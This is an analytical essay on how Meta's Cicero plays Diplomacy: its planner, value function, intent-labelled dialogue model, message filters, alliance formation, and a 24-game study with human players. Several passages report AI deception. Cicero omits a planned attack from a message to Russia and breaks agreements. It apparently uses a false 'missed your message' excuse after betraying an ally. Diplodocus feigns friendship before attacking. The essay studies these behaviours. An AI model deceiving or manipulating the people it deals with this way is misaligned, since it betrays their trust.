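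Cicero's anchor is also an imitation model, so a false thank-you can shift it in the same way. But the planner then compares the expected scores of the two convoys. Suppose that after the message, the anchor gives Belgium a probability of 85% and Norway 5%. At λ = 0.003, this gives Belgium an advantage of 0.003 × log(0.85/0.05), or about 0.9 percentage points of score. If Norway's expected score is higher than Belgium's by more than that, Cicero still convoys to Norway.

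Bakhtin and colleagues write that planning eliminates the weakness. That seems slightly too strong, since a false message could still change which of two nearly equal plans Cicero chooses. It might also keep a better plan off the list of 35 candidates. But someone trying to talk Cicero into a serious blunder would usually fail.

Simulated games support this. The researchers tested a setting that made Cicero send about four times as many messages. Against six imitation agents, this raised its average score from 32.0% to 50.4%. The agents had learned that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well, so Cicero could win their cooperation just by writing more. Against six copies of Cicero, this version averaged 15.7%, with a standard error of 1.2 points, which is not clearly different from an equal share of 14.3%. Messages alone apparently had little effect on agents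 that also considered their own interests.

### A value function trained without conversation

Everything in this process depends on the value function. Training it on the results of human games would be difficult because webDiplomacy's records contain only about 100,000 results, and a single game's result is a very noisy measure of the value of a mid-game position.

Self-play can supply far more games, but having seven copies of Cicero negotiate every turn would have taken an enormous amount of computation. Training without the conversations, as if the game were no-press, would ignore the fact that people who can talk coordinate their attacks. This coordination makes a position between two strong neighbours more dangerous in full-press Diplomacy than in a game where those neighbours have to guess each other's plans.

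The researchers' solution was to copy the effects of conversation without simulating the conversations. They trained an imitation model to predict the orders of all seven players jointly from the board and recent orders. If France often attacks Munich in the same turn that Germany supports the attack, the model learns that these orders go together, even though its inputs don't include the messages in which the two players arranged them. The training data also included no-press games, but an input indicated which kind of game each one was, and the researchers set this input to full-press during self-play.

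This model became the anchor for a variant of piKL called CoShar piKL, short for "correlated and shared". Ordinary piKL gives each player a separate anchor. CoShar piKL has one anchor for whole combinations of orders:

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp( Σ *Q*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) / λ ), summed over all players *i*

Here *a* is a combination of orders for all seven players, τ(*a*) is how often people play that combination, and *Q*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) is the score player *i* can expect from their own orders, given what the others tend to play alongside those orders. If the anchor contained no correlations, this would be the same as ordinary piKL.

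The formula adds up seven expected scores, but each *Q*ᵢ counts only player *i*'s own score, so it favours whichever orders are best for that player, regardless of how the others do. The tendency to act together comes from the anchor, which records what people did after talking.

CoShar piKL is too slow to run in full because 35 candidate actions for each of seven players make about 64 billion combinations. The researchers used an approximation called Correlated Best Response, or Cor-BR. It draws combinations as if the players chose independently, each weighing human habit against expected score. It then reweights each combination by how often people play it relative to how often independent choices would produce it. Cicero uses the same method during a game to combine its six predictions.

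During training, the program uses Cor-BR on every turn to find a joint policy, with λ fixed at 0.03. It trains its policy network to move a small step towards this policy, and its value network to predict the scores it would lead to. Then it plays one of the combinations. This method takes one step per turn and spreads the work over the whole of training, whereas CoShar piKL would repeat its calculation many times in each position. As in Diplodocus's training, the human anchor stays fixed.

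The resulting value function assumes that players will keep coordinating about as well as people do when they can talk. But its only inputs are the board and recent orders, so its estimate is the same whether a neighbour is friendly or hostile, unless the difference shows in their moves.

### Testing the value function

Bakhtin and colleagues compared four value functions by giving each to the same kind of agent. The agent played against six imitation agents that coordinated their moves, and separately in a mixed group of planning agents that acted independently. The table gives average scores, with standard errors of about one point.

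| How the value function learned | Against six coordinating agents | Among independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, each player separately | 45% | 17% |
| Imitation, all players jointly | 46% | 15% |
| Self-play, each player separately | 47% | 26% |
| Self-play, all players jointly (Cicero) | 55% | 22% |

The third row shows the method that Bakhtin and colleagues had developed for Diplodocus. Against coordinating opponents, it was hardly better than imitation, and Cicero's version scored eight points higher than the Diplodocus method. Among independent agents, Cicero's version scored four points lower. This would be expected if the joint training had built an assumption of coordination into the value function, because that assumption is a handicap when nobody coordinates.

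The test somewhat favours Cicero's method, because the coordinating opponents imitated recorded human games, which also supplied the anchor used in training. The test shows that the value function suits that model of human coordination, but real players may coordinate differently.

Another experiment tested whether the joint models capture coordination. Six agents played against a single planning agent without exchanging messages. Between them, the six took 47% of the score when each used an imitation model to choose its moves independently, 52% when they drew their moves from a joint imitation model, and 54% when they used Cicero's self-play policy.

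The researchers also tested the value function within the complete system, playing 280 games for each comparison. Against six imitation agents, Cicero averaged 32.0%, but this fell to 25.8% with a value function learned only from human games. (Cicero's average in the human league was also 25.8%, by coincidence.) Against six copies of the normal Cicero, the weakened version averaged 8.2%, and an agent that only imitated people averaged 4.5%.

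### How much the conversation changes the plan

For the league games with humans, the researchers compared Cicero's final orders with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before any player had sent a message that turn. They counted the supported moves in which Cicero and another player coordinated, with one supporting a move that the other actually made. The starting orders would have produced 2.1 of these per game, and the final orders produced 2.6. Diplodocus, which can't read messages, would have produced 1.6 in the same positions. The human players managed 3.5. Conversation brought Cicero's orders closer to those of its allies, but people still coordinated considerably better.

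Simulated games give less certain evidence of how much Cicero gains from reading messages. A version that sent no messages but read the ones it received averaged 13.7% against six imitation agents. When it also ignored incoming messages, it averaged 10.8%. Each figure has a standard error of just over one point, so the difference could be due to chance.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 180 games in which Cicero played only against itself. In each game, three of the seven copies could communicate and the other four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, only messages about game moves, or random messages taken from old games. Messages about moves worked best, but they gained the three only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Wongkamjan and colleagues see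 this as evidence that Cicero's success comes mainly from its tactics.

Meta's simulations suggest that communication matters somewhat more. A Cicero that neither sent nor read messages averaged 10.5% against six normal copies, clearly below an equal share. However, Wongkamjan and colleagues compared real messages with random ones rather than silence, and only three players in their games could talk. Their margin of error also allows for a gain of up to 0.9 centres. Neither experiment included human players, who may respond quite differently to Cicero's messages.

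## How planned moves steer Cicero's messages

For each message Cicero sends, the planner gives the language model a set of orders for Cicero and a set for the recipient. Bakhtin and colleagues call these orders the *intent* of the message. For example, if the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

A model that only imitated recorded messages would propose the moves people usually propose, good or bad. With intents, the planner can choose better moves to propose. But the language model first has to learn how messages relate to moves, and the records of human games don't show the plan behind each message.

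### What counts as an intent

The intent of a message is the set of actions that the sender and recipient would most likely take if all talk stopped after it arrived. It covers the current turn through the next turn in which units move. A message often mentions only a small part of its intent. If England writes to France, "I'll support you into Belgium," the intent includes England's support order and France's move to Belgium, but also the orders for every other English and French unit.

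The researchers considered richer kinds of intent, which could have made the model focus on particular moves, discuss a third player's moves or adopt a certain tone. These would have been harder to infer from human messages, harder for the planner to choose and more likely to be unlike anything in the model's training data.

### Adding intents to 12.9 million messages

The researchers wanted to label each recorded message with what the players appeared to be agreeing on, even when the sender was lying. The orders the two players submitted at the end of the turn don't always match what they said. England may promise to leave the English Channel while planning to stay, or may mean it and later change its mind. In both cases, using the submitted orders as the label would pair a promise to leave with an order to stay. A model trained on many such pairs would learn that messages needn't match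 their intents.

They began by looking for dishonest turns, using a dialogue model trained without intents. For each turn, this model estimated how likely the players were to start the next turn with complaints such as "you lied to me last turn". The turn's lie score is the highest total for any pair of players:

lie score = max over pairs (*i*, *j*) of Σ P(*i* sends *m* to *j* at the start of the next turn), summed over complaints *m*

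The researchers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. This method doesn't require anyone to label lies by hand, but it finds only lies that a victim would probably complain about. The researchers chose the 5% cutoff, so it doesn't measure how often people lie in Diplomacy.

Next, they trained an intent model on the remaining turns to predict players' orders from the board and the conversation. For every message in the records, they then did the following:

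1. They cut off the conversation right after the message, so that later changes of plan couldn't affect the label.
2. They added two invented messages in which each player tells the other "I've entered those orders." This leads the model to treat whatever the players were discussing as settled.
3. They had the model predict the sender's orders from all of the sender's conversations up to that point.
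4. They had it predict the recipient's orders from the conversation between these two players alone, as if the recipient were coordinating with nobody else.

To test the labels, the researchers wrote down the orders implied by each of 194 messages, then counted how often the predicted intent contained those orders. For example, "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" implies an order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. Each row in the table adds one improvement to the row above.

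| Intent model | Intents containing the right orders |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% |
| Starting from a model trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| With the invented agreement messages | 93% |
| Trained only on turns judged truthful | 97% |

The test set is small, and the last improvement amounts to about eight messages. The test also checks only the orders that a message implies, not the rest of the intent, but those orders matter most for teaching a model to write about the moves it receives.

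### Choosing which moves to discuss

During a game, Cicero's part of the intent is the move it currently plans to make. Basing messages on this plan helps Cicero coordinate with allies, but it can also reveal an attack to its target.

The action chosen for the recipient must pass two tests. In the planner's predictions, it must be at least a tenth as likely as the recipient's most likely action. It must also be at least a tenth as likely as the top choice of a second model, which imitates the intents of human messages at that point in a conversation. From the actions that pass both tests, Cicero picks the one that gives it the highest expected score if it makes its own planned move.

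Suppose Cicero, playing Italy, plans to attack Greece and is writing to Austria. Three of Austria's options might look like this:

| Austria's orders | Planner's prediction | Probability as a human intent | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold its position | 60% | 50% | 16% |
| Support the attack on Greece | 25% | 30% | 19% |
| Let Italy take Trieste | 1% | 10% | 23% |

Cicero would gain most if Austria gave up Trieste, but the predicted chance of that is below the planner's cutoff, which is 6% here. Cicero instead asks for support in Greece, although Austria is more likely to hold. The planner's predictions favour moves that benefit the recipient as well as moves that people commonly make, so Cicero can suggest something better for Austria than a typical human ally would. Passing the cutoff doesn't guarantee that a proposal benefits Austria, because the conversation can also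 make Austria likely to agree.

Cicero's language model suggested good moves to a human player because the planner had already found those moves and supplied them in the intent, according to the Cicero team. The team gave this explanation as MetaAI_Official in a Reddit question-and-answer session in December 2022. A user named ClayStep had noticed the good suggestions and asked whether the language model could choose Cicero's moves too.

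The planner chooses only the current turn's moves. For later turns, the model that imitates human intents fills in likely orders. This saves time, and planning those turns matters less because the future position is so uncertain. So when Cicero offers to help another player next year, the planner has not checked whether helping would be a good idea.

The plan also affects whom Cicero writes to. A model trained on the timing of human messages predicts whether to write to each player, but it doesn't take the plan as input and would send too few messages. Brown and colleagues found that the top 5% of players wrote almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. They therefore added a rule that Cicero tries to write to any player with whom its initial plan involves a support order, a convoy or an attack on a common opponent. During the first two game years, Cicero tries to write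 to everyone each turn. After that, the rule applied to at least one player in about two-thirds of turns.

### The dialogue model

The model that writes the messages has 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a neural network learns. This was small even in 2022. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a LessWrong forum commentary, points out that GPT-3 had 175 billion two years earlier. Meta's researchers started from a model trained on internet text and trained it further on intent-labelled messages from 40,408 Diplomacy games.

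Besides the intent, the model receives the player's conversations, the position, recent orders and details such as how long each turn lasts. It also receives a player rating from 1 to 5, which the researchers always set to 5 during games so that the model imitates the top fifth of players. For Cicero's first message of a game, they insert two sample messages by Diplomacy experts into the conversation history, because the model's opening messages otherwise varied a lot in quality. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, people preferred the messages written with these samples 73% of the time.

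In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays England and sends different messages from the same position depending on its intent. When the intent is to convoy an army to Belgium with French and German help, it asks both countries for support. When the intent is to convoy the army to Norway and attack Russia through the Barents Sea, it tells Germany about both moves but asks Russia only whether it would mind an English army in Norway. The message to Russia fits the intent but leaves out the planned attack, which Russia would most want to know about.

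In a broader test, two expert players rated unfiltered messages in 126 positions. They compared Cicero's model with one that didn't receive intents and one that received only the conversation. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the messages people wrote, and lower is better.

| Model receives | Fits the position | Fits the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% | 8.02 |
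| Conversation and position | 84% | 83% | 29% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, position and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% | 7.70 |

Giving the model the board position accounted for most of the improvement in how well its messages described the board. Adding intents mainly helped the messages match the plan, raising the number that matched from 105 to 117 out of 126. Even with intents, about one message in eight didn't fit the position. The experts didn't know which model had written each message, but they had co-written the Cicero paper and chosen positions they found interesting, so these figures may not hold for ordinary play.

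Better messages don't necessarily win more games, and the evidence on whether they do is weak. In simulations against six imitation agents, a version of Cicero without intents or filters did slightly better than the full version, averaging 35.5% instead of 32.0%. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the extra messages it could send, since those agents respond to friendly messages almost regardless of content. Against six normal copies of Cicero, it averaged 14.5%, about an equal share among seven players. Human players would presumably be less forgiving of nonsense, but the team confirmed through its Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, that it never tested a version without intents on people. The researchers expected that version to frustrate players and be quickly recognised as an AI.

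### Filtering the messages

The language model usually writes several candidate messages, and Cicero runs them through a series of filters before sending one. The table shows how the filters performed in tests and what share of messages each one rejected in actual use. A message can fail more than one filter, so the rejection rates can't be added together.

| Filter | Test result | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
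| 16 nonsense classifiers | Caught 83% of nonsense | 53% of messages in league games |
| Intent correspondence | Caught 65% of messages that contradicted the intent | 19% of messages in live games |
| Value filter | Experts preferred kept messages over rejected ones 62% of the time | 3 of 8 candidates, in roughly 15% of cases |
| Simple rules | No test reported | 15% of a sample from league games |

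Cicero uses 16 classifiers to detect nonsense and rejects a message if any of them rates it too likely to be nonsense. The researchers trained each classifier to tell real messages from bad ones. To make bad messages, they changed a name in some real ones, such as replacing Paris with Picardy. In others, they hid half of the words and had a model fill the gaps without access to the board or the conversation. They also deleted recent messages from a conversation so that a real reply no longer made sense. Some classifiers target known weaknesses of the dialogue model, such as miscounting armies, mishandling words like "can't" and giving bad reasons after "because".

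This makes the filter very strict. The researchers set its thresholds using 1,448 messages, of which experts had labelled 348 as nonsense. It caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all the messages, which means it also threw out more than half of the sensible ones. Among the messages that passed, the share of nonsense fell from 24% to about 6%. (The 83% in the table comes from separate messages and is the fairer estimate of how much the filter catches.)

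The classifiers can reject some sensible messages without much harm because the model can write more. On average, it needed 2.7 attempts to produce a message that passed. The greater danger is that a strict filter lets through only bland messages like "ok", which rarely contain mistakes. Brown and colleagues checked for this and found that filtering reduced the median length of messages with at least 30 characters by only 1.7%.

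The next filter, called intent correspondence, is meant to catch messages that contradict Cicero's plan. A model predicts Cicero's orders from the conversation, once without the candidate message and once with it. If the message lowers the predicted probability of the planned orders by more than a small threshold, Cicero rejects it. For example, if Cicero plans to move from Munich to Burgundy, the message "Munich is staying put" should make the predicted probability of that move much lower.

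Only 20 of the 1,013 test messages contradicted the plan. The filter caught 13 of them and also rejected about 240 other messages. The researchers chose the threshold using these same messages, so the filter may perform worse on other messages. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five self-play games agreed that most of the rejected messages didn't clearly contradict the plan, but thought the conversations were better without them because many were "generic waffle".

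A message can be accurate and match the plan but still hurt Cicero, for instance by warning Germany of an attack on Munich. To estimate this harm, the value filter uses the planner to predict how the recipient would act after reading each of eight candidate messages. It then calculates Cicero's expected score for each one if Cicero makes its planned move.

Suppose the attack on Munich is worth 19% after a vague message and 17% after one that reveals it. That gap is large enough to trigger the filter, which applies whenever the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.7 percentage points or by a factor of 1.1. Cicero then drops the three lowest-scoring messages and picks one of the other five at random. The researchers chose this over always sending the best-scoring message because they wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the conversation too much. The experts preferred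 the kept messages 62% of the time, which suggests a real but modest benefit.

This filter accounts only for how a message affects the recipient's orders for the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero doesn't model how its messages affect a relationship over the rest of the game. The filter would keep a message that saves half a point now even if that message could lose Cicero an ally later.

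Cicero also uses simple rules to reject exact repetitions, offensive language and some very short messages, which tend to lead to more short messages. Another rule bans about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone", "previous game" and "internet". People often mention such things when they play, so the model had learned to make up personal details, earlier games and technical problems of its own.

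### What the separation achieves and where it leaks

The language model that writes the messages doesn't choose Cicero's orders or decide which of the current turn's moves to propose. It also doesn't have to work out whether a move is legal or wise. It was trained entirely by imitation, so it was never rewarded for writing messages that won games.

The separation also makes Cicero easier to study. When Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games between Cicero and human players, they could record 2,632 of Cicero's intents directly and compare them with its messages and final orders. They had to ask the human players to enter their planned moves before negotiating. They later used the value function without the dialogue model to look for deceptive offers by other players.

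But an intent consists only of orders, and people discuss much more than orders. Bakhtin and colleagues note that intents give Cicero little control over when to reveal information, ask questions or explain its actions. In one of their test games, Cicero, playing Austria, encourages Italy to launch a naval campaign against Turkey, arguing that it would be especially strong because Turkey has committed heavily against Russia. Intents don't include arguments like this, so the language model has to compose them from the position and from what people have written in similar games.

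The same freedom lets the model invent things. Before filtering, it often described impossible plans or moves that had never happened. It also picked up habits from its training data that are unrelated to strategy. For example, it tended to call other players "he" because about three-quarters of the third-person pronouns in the recorded messages were masculine.

Cicero's messages can also contradict each other. In an example Meta published, Cicero, playing Austria, asks Italy to move an army from Apulia to Venice, then later says it is "not a fan of the move to Venice". Italy, played by one of the researchers, protests that the move was Cicero's idea. The exchange doesn't show whether Cicero's plan had changed or the language model had made a mistake. The intent-correspondence filter wouldn't necessarily catch such a reversal, because it checks a message against Cicero's own current orders,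 not its earlier messages.

The two parts also influence each other. As Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis explain in Communications of the ACM, what a player should do depends on what others will do, which depends partly on what the player tells them, and what to tell them depends on what the player wants to do. Cicero handles this by replanning after every message it sends or receives, so another player's unexpected suggestion can become part of its plan.

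A mistake by the language model can also change Cicero's plan. Suppose Cicero plans to stay in the English Channel, but the language model writes a message promising to leave. The promise might lower the anchor's probability of staying from 80% to 30% and raise its probability of leaving from 5% to 60%. With Cicero's anchor strength of 0.003, leaving previously had to be worth over 0.8 percentage points more than staying for Cicero to choose it. After the promise, Cicero leaves unless staying is worth at least 0.2 points more, so it keeps the mistaken promise if the two moves are about equally good.

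The filters should stop such a message, but they may make some of the same mistakes as the planner. The anchor model, the intent model and the 16 nonsense classifiers all started from the same type of smaller language model, trained on the same Diplomacy messages. If an unusual phrase causes an error in one of them, it may well cause errors in the others.

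## How alliances form within one game

Cicero's planner works out only the current turn, but alliances in Diplomacy can last for most of a game. Meta (2022) nonetheless reported that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with the other humans. It also claimed that Cicero could foresee needing a particular player's support later and plan how to win that player over. The researchers' own paper contradicts the claim about foresight, at least for Cicero's messages.

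### Three abilities that look alike

"Relationship-building" can refer to any of these abilities:

- *Acting as an ally* means giving orders that help another player and exchanging messages to arrange them.
- *Predicting cooperation* means estimating who is likely to help, stay out of the way or attack.
- *Investing in trust* means giving something up now so that another player will be more willing to help later.

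Suppose Italy supports an Austrian move into Serbia, although the Italian unit would be slightly more useful elsewhere. Italy may expect Austria to support an Italian move this turn, or it may hope that a grateful Austria will help in two years. The order is the same either way, so we can't tell just from watching Cicero help other players whether it was trying to build trust for later.

Cicero acts as an ally. It coordinated moves with people throughout the league, and Bakhtin and colleagues describe its discussion with Italy of a naval campaign against Turkey as "building an alliance". *AI Deception* (2023) lists agreements that Cicero later broke, but a later betrayal does not mean there was no alliance before it. Cicero also predicts whether other players will cooperate. In one case, its forecast of England's move depended on England's reply to a peace offer.

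According to Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero considered only how a conversation would change the orders players gave that turn. It took no account of what a message might do to a relationship later in the game, so it could not plan to invest in trust. When Cicero proposed a long campaign with another player, it had not compared a lasting partnership with the alternatives.

The researchers can say without contradiction that Cicero built alliances but didn't plan them. Meta's claim about foresight is harder to defend. In one Meta demonstration game, Cicero asked one player for immediate support while pressing another to consider an alliance later on. People often write such messages, so a model trained to imitate people will write them too, whether or not its planning extends that far ahead.

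*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) separates messages about moves from messages that build trust and mutual understanding, which it calls "rapport". Cicero's intents contain only orders, so the planner can steer what Cicero writes about moves, but the rapport comes almost entirely from imitation.

### Where an alliance can exist in Cicero

None of the models that Bakhtin and colleagues list keeps a trust score or a record of Cicero's allies. Any evidence of an alliance, such as one with Austria, must therefore be in the models' ordinary inputs.

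Alliances form most obviously in the conversation. Cicero's language models receive messages from earlier turns as well as the current one, so a friendly history leads the anchor policy to predict more cooperation and the dialogue model to write as people write to their friends. But the input is limited to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the position and recent orders. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, so the oldest ones probably dropped out well before the end.

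An alliance can start and continue this way without any part of Cicero planning it. In one of the sample messages that set the style of Cicero's openings, Austria proposes an alliance to Turkey and offers to help it take Rumania or Sevastopol. If Cicero writes something similar and Turkey answers warmly, the anchor assigns a higher probability to Turkey cooperating. The planner then finds joint moves worth proposing, and the dialogue model proposes them. If the moves succeed, the next turn begins with a friendlier conversation and the cycle repeats.

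Recent orders can also help an alliance continue. The value function estimates the score from the current and previous positions and the latest orders, but not from messages. When the planner simulates a turn, the simulated orders become part of the history that the value function uses.

This might allow a limited kind of investment. Suppose supporting Austria lowers Italy's expected score by one percentage point but raises the chance of Austrian help next year from 40% to 60%. If that help is worth eight points, the higher chance of getting it adds 1.6 points, which more than offsets the loss. People who have just helped each other probably tend to continue, and Cicero's self-play training stayed close to human play. The value function may therefore have learned to rate a position higher when it follows a friendly order. The researchers' tests of the value function measured playing strength,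 so they don't show whether it learned this.

Even then, Cicero could invest in an alliance only through its orders. A kind word, a useful warning or an explanation could affect its plans by changing the orders it predicted the recipient would give that turn, but its planning gave no value to goodwill that lasted beyond the turn.

Orders alone can persuade a player to cooperate. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls a game against Diplodocus, the no-press bot. He was playing Austria, and Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of his home centres, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units where they stood, which had no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took this as an offer to work together. Once he started cooperating and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus launched a crippling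 attack.

Diplodocus replans every turn, and another expert had noticed that it seemed to reconsider its alliances just as often. It may have supported Zijlstra while that looked best and attacked when he gave it an opening, rather than planning the betrayal from the start. One game isn't enough to tell which happened.

An alliance with Cicero depends in large part on what the other player remembers. A person who remembers Cicero's help in 1902 may still be loyal in 1905, so Cicero can benefit from the alliance even if its inputs no longer include any record of that help.

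### An apology that nobody planned

Zijlstra also describes Cicero doing something that looks very much like managing a relationship. When Cicero was about to make a move that an ally would dislike, it often stopped writing to that ally. On the next turn, it apologised for not seeing the ally's message in time and said it would otherwise have changed its orders. The ally often accepted this as an understandable mistake and kept working with Cicero, which by then had a better position. According to Zijlstra, this worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use the excuse repeatedly on the same player.

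Zijlstra's explanation for Cicero's behavior is simpler than the one that would apply to a person, who would be protecting a friendship they expected to need. Messages that honestly reflected a hostile plan would have hurt Cicero's prospects, so its filters rejected them all and it sent nothing. On the next turn, the history contained an unanswered message, so the dialogue model produced what people often write after a silence.

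Zijlstra attributes the silence to the filter that checks whether a message is strategically useful, but the published version of that filter removes only three of eight candidate messages. Other filters, or the model that decides whether to write at all, must have contributed. His account is one team member's recollection and doesn't include a count of how often any of this happened.

Still, the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that *AI Finds A Way* overstates the case when it describes Cicero as having "learned to exploit features of the communication phase". Cicero's dialogue model was never rewarded for winning, so it couldn't have learned the apology because it worked. It copied the apology from people, who had already learned that it worked.

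### What the support orders show

Support for another player's unit is the most concrete sign of an alliance, because it uses up the supporting unit's turn. Bakhtin and colleagues counted these orders in the 40 league games. A support hold strengthens a unit that stays put, and a support move strengthens one that advances. A support move is coordinated if the other unit makes the move. The table gives averages per game.

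| Orders | Support holds for others | Support moves for others | Coordinated support moves | Supports that changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, final orders | 2.80 | 4.08 | 2.60 | 1.48 |
| Cicero, before the turn's messages | 2.23 | 3.55 | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Diplodocus-High | 3.75 | 3.63 | 1.58 | 0.98 |
| Human players | 2.12 | 4.80 | 3.51 | 1.72 |

The last two columns include support a player received as well as support they gave. Only Cicero's final orders and the human orders were played.

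Cicero and human players each gave other players just under seven support orders per game. But Cicero used more of its orders to support units that stayed put, and its support moves matched an ally's move less often. Diplodocus-High would have given the most support but achieved the least with it. Many of its orders would have been support holds like those Zijlstra received, which an ally doesn't need to know about in advance.

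Over 40 games, Cicero's final orders produced 104 coordinated support moves, while its starting orders would have produced 83. The difference of 21, or about one every two games, measures only the effect of messages from the current turn, because the starting orders already reflected earlier conversations.

The comparison also favours the final orders because the other players chose their moves after hearing about Cicero's later plans. They might have coordinated with its original plans if it had kept to them. The counts show that Cicero and its allies adjusted to each other during a turn, but not how much help Cicero would have lost by staying silent.

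### Simulated games reward the number of messages

The researchers tried to measure the value of talking by changing one agent and playing it against six identical opponents. The imitation agents choose their moves and message topics by copying people. An equal share among the seven players is 14.3%, and the standard errors are at most 1.9 points.

| Single agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six copies of Cicero |
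|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero without nonsense filters | 35.8% | not reported |
| Cicero without intents or any filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero with extra messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero with extra messages, without intents or filters | 52.0% | not reported |
| Cicero sending no messages | 13.7% | not reported |
| Cicero neither sending nor reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
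| Diplodocus-High | 11.3% | not reported |
| Imitation agent with extra messages | 23.6% | 4.8% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent sending no messages | 1.1% | not reported |

Against imitation agents, an agent's score rises almost perfectly with the number of messages it sends. An imitation agent that sends none is almost wiped out, while one that sends more than the others gets well over an equal share. Cicero's planning also raises its score a lot, but a silent Cicero does slightly worse than an ordinary imitation agent.

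The content of the messages hardly seems to matter. Removing the intents and filters leaves Cicero's score the same or higher, because it can then send more messages. As with the false thank-you to England, the imitation agents respond to pleasant messages as a cause of good relations rather than a sign of them, so sending these agents many pleasant but meaningless messages works as well as sending a good proposal.

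A developer who relied on these opponents would draw bad conclusions, because the best-scoring version in the table writes as much as possible, with no intents or filters, and the researchers expected people to find that frustrating.

The league offers a rough check on the simulations. Cicero played there with the setting that produced extra messages, which the researchers switched off in most simulations to make the comparison with imitation agents fairer. With it on, Cicero scored 50.4% against imitation agents, 15.7% against copies of Cicero, and 25.8% against people. Many things differed between these games, so the gap isn't a precise measure of error. But neither imitation agents nor copies of Cicero were a good substitute for human opponents, even for predicting the overall score.

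The games against copies of Cicero give better evidence that communication helps, because an agent that neither sent nor read messages scored about a quarter less than an equal share in them. That evidence is still limited, because copies of Cicero share the same models and conventions and can't be charmed or offended in all the ways people can.

### Twenty-four games with people

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested Cicero's communication with human players in a 2024 study. They ran 24 games, each with two to four humans and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Humans filled 69 seats in total and Cicero filled 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Games usually ended after fourteen turns of movement, with ten minutes of negotiation per turn.

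Unlike the league players, these people knew they were playing with a machine, and they guessed which powers it controlled. Their guesses became fairly accurate. The F-score, which combines the share of accusations that were correct with the share of bots found, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end, out of a maximum of 1.

#### Comparing messages with moves

The researchers measured persuasion and broken promises by comparing the plans they had collected, from people and from Cicero's intents, with the messages and final orders.

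The messages were harder to process. Annotators translated 8,878 passages from earlier human games into abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. About half contained nothing about a move. The researchers then trained a program to do the same translation, which raised its agreement with the annotators from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100.

With these records, broken commitments and persuasion are simple to define. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden and then does something else, it has broken a commitment. If Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but moves to Sweden after England suggests it, England has persuaded Germany. If Germany was already planning to move to Sweden, England's suggestion doesn't count as persuasion.

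#### Winning

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, clearly more than the 14 or so it would have won if every player had been equally skilled. Wongkamjan and colleagues say this strongly suggests superhuman strategy, but the result is much less impressive than it sounds because Cicero held 59% of the seats.

The final number of supply centres is more informative. Cicero averaged more than the humans with each of the seven powers, by between 0.2 centres for Italy and 6.9 for Austria. Some of the human averages come from very few games, with only five for England.

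Better tactics could explain Cicero's results, but so could easier cooperation between copies of Cicero. The copies sent nearly twice as many messages to each other as to humans, although each copy met only slightly more copies than humans. A human player often had several copies as neighbours, all sharing the same conventions and talking a lot among themselves.

#### Persuasion and broken commitments

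About 8% of messages attempted to persuade someone, whether the sender was Cicero or a human. Success varied much more.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Successful persuasion attempts | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 7.0% | 0.6% |

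People persuaded each other about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them. The figure for human pairs is based on only about 180 attempts, but the difference is large. People who suspected they were talking to a program may have been less willing to change their plans, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that Cicero argued badly. Cicero also tends to propose moves the recipient is already likely to make, which is a sensible way to coordinate but leaves fewer chances to change someone's mind.

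A detector flagged fewer broken commitments per message for Cicero than for human players, but it was unreliable. In a check of 4,792 messages, it caught 20 of 28 broken commitments and raised 19 false alarms. Cicero also wrote about twice as many messages per seat as humans, and the detector flagged about 1.3 broken commitments per player and game for Cicero and 1.4 for humans. The lower rate per message is therefore weak evidence that Cicero let its allies down less often during a game.

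People nevertheless suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. These suspicions didn't reliably identify lies. Human players admitted to 45 lies in messages to each other, but the recipients made 162 accusations and spotted only five of those lies.

Human players also lied more to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7% to Cicero and 0.6% to humans, but they divide both counts by all the messages humans sent. Dividing each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%. The researchers suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they thought it wouldn't hold a grudge.

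The survey responses are consistent with this. Of 42 responses, 52% disagreed that the player had been able to make plans with the AIs, while 31% disagreed that the player had been able to do so with other players. Only 17% agreed that the AIs communicated transparently, compared with 45% for humans. Meta's claim that people often preferred to work with Cicero came from games in which they didn't know it was an AI.

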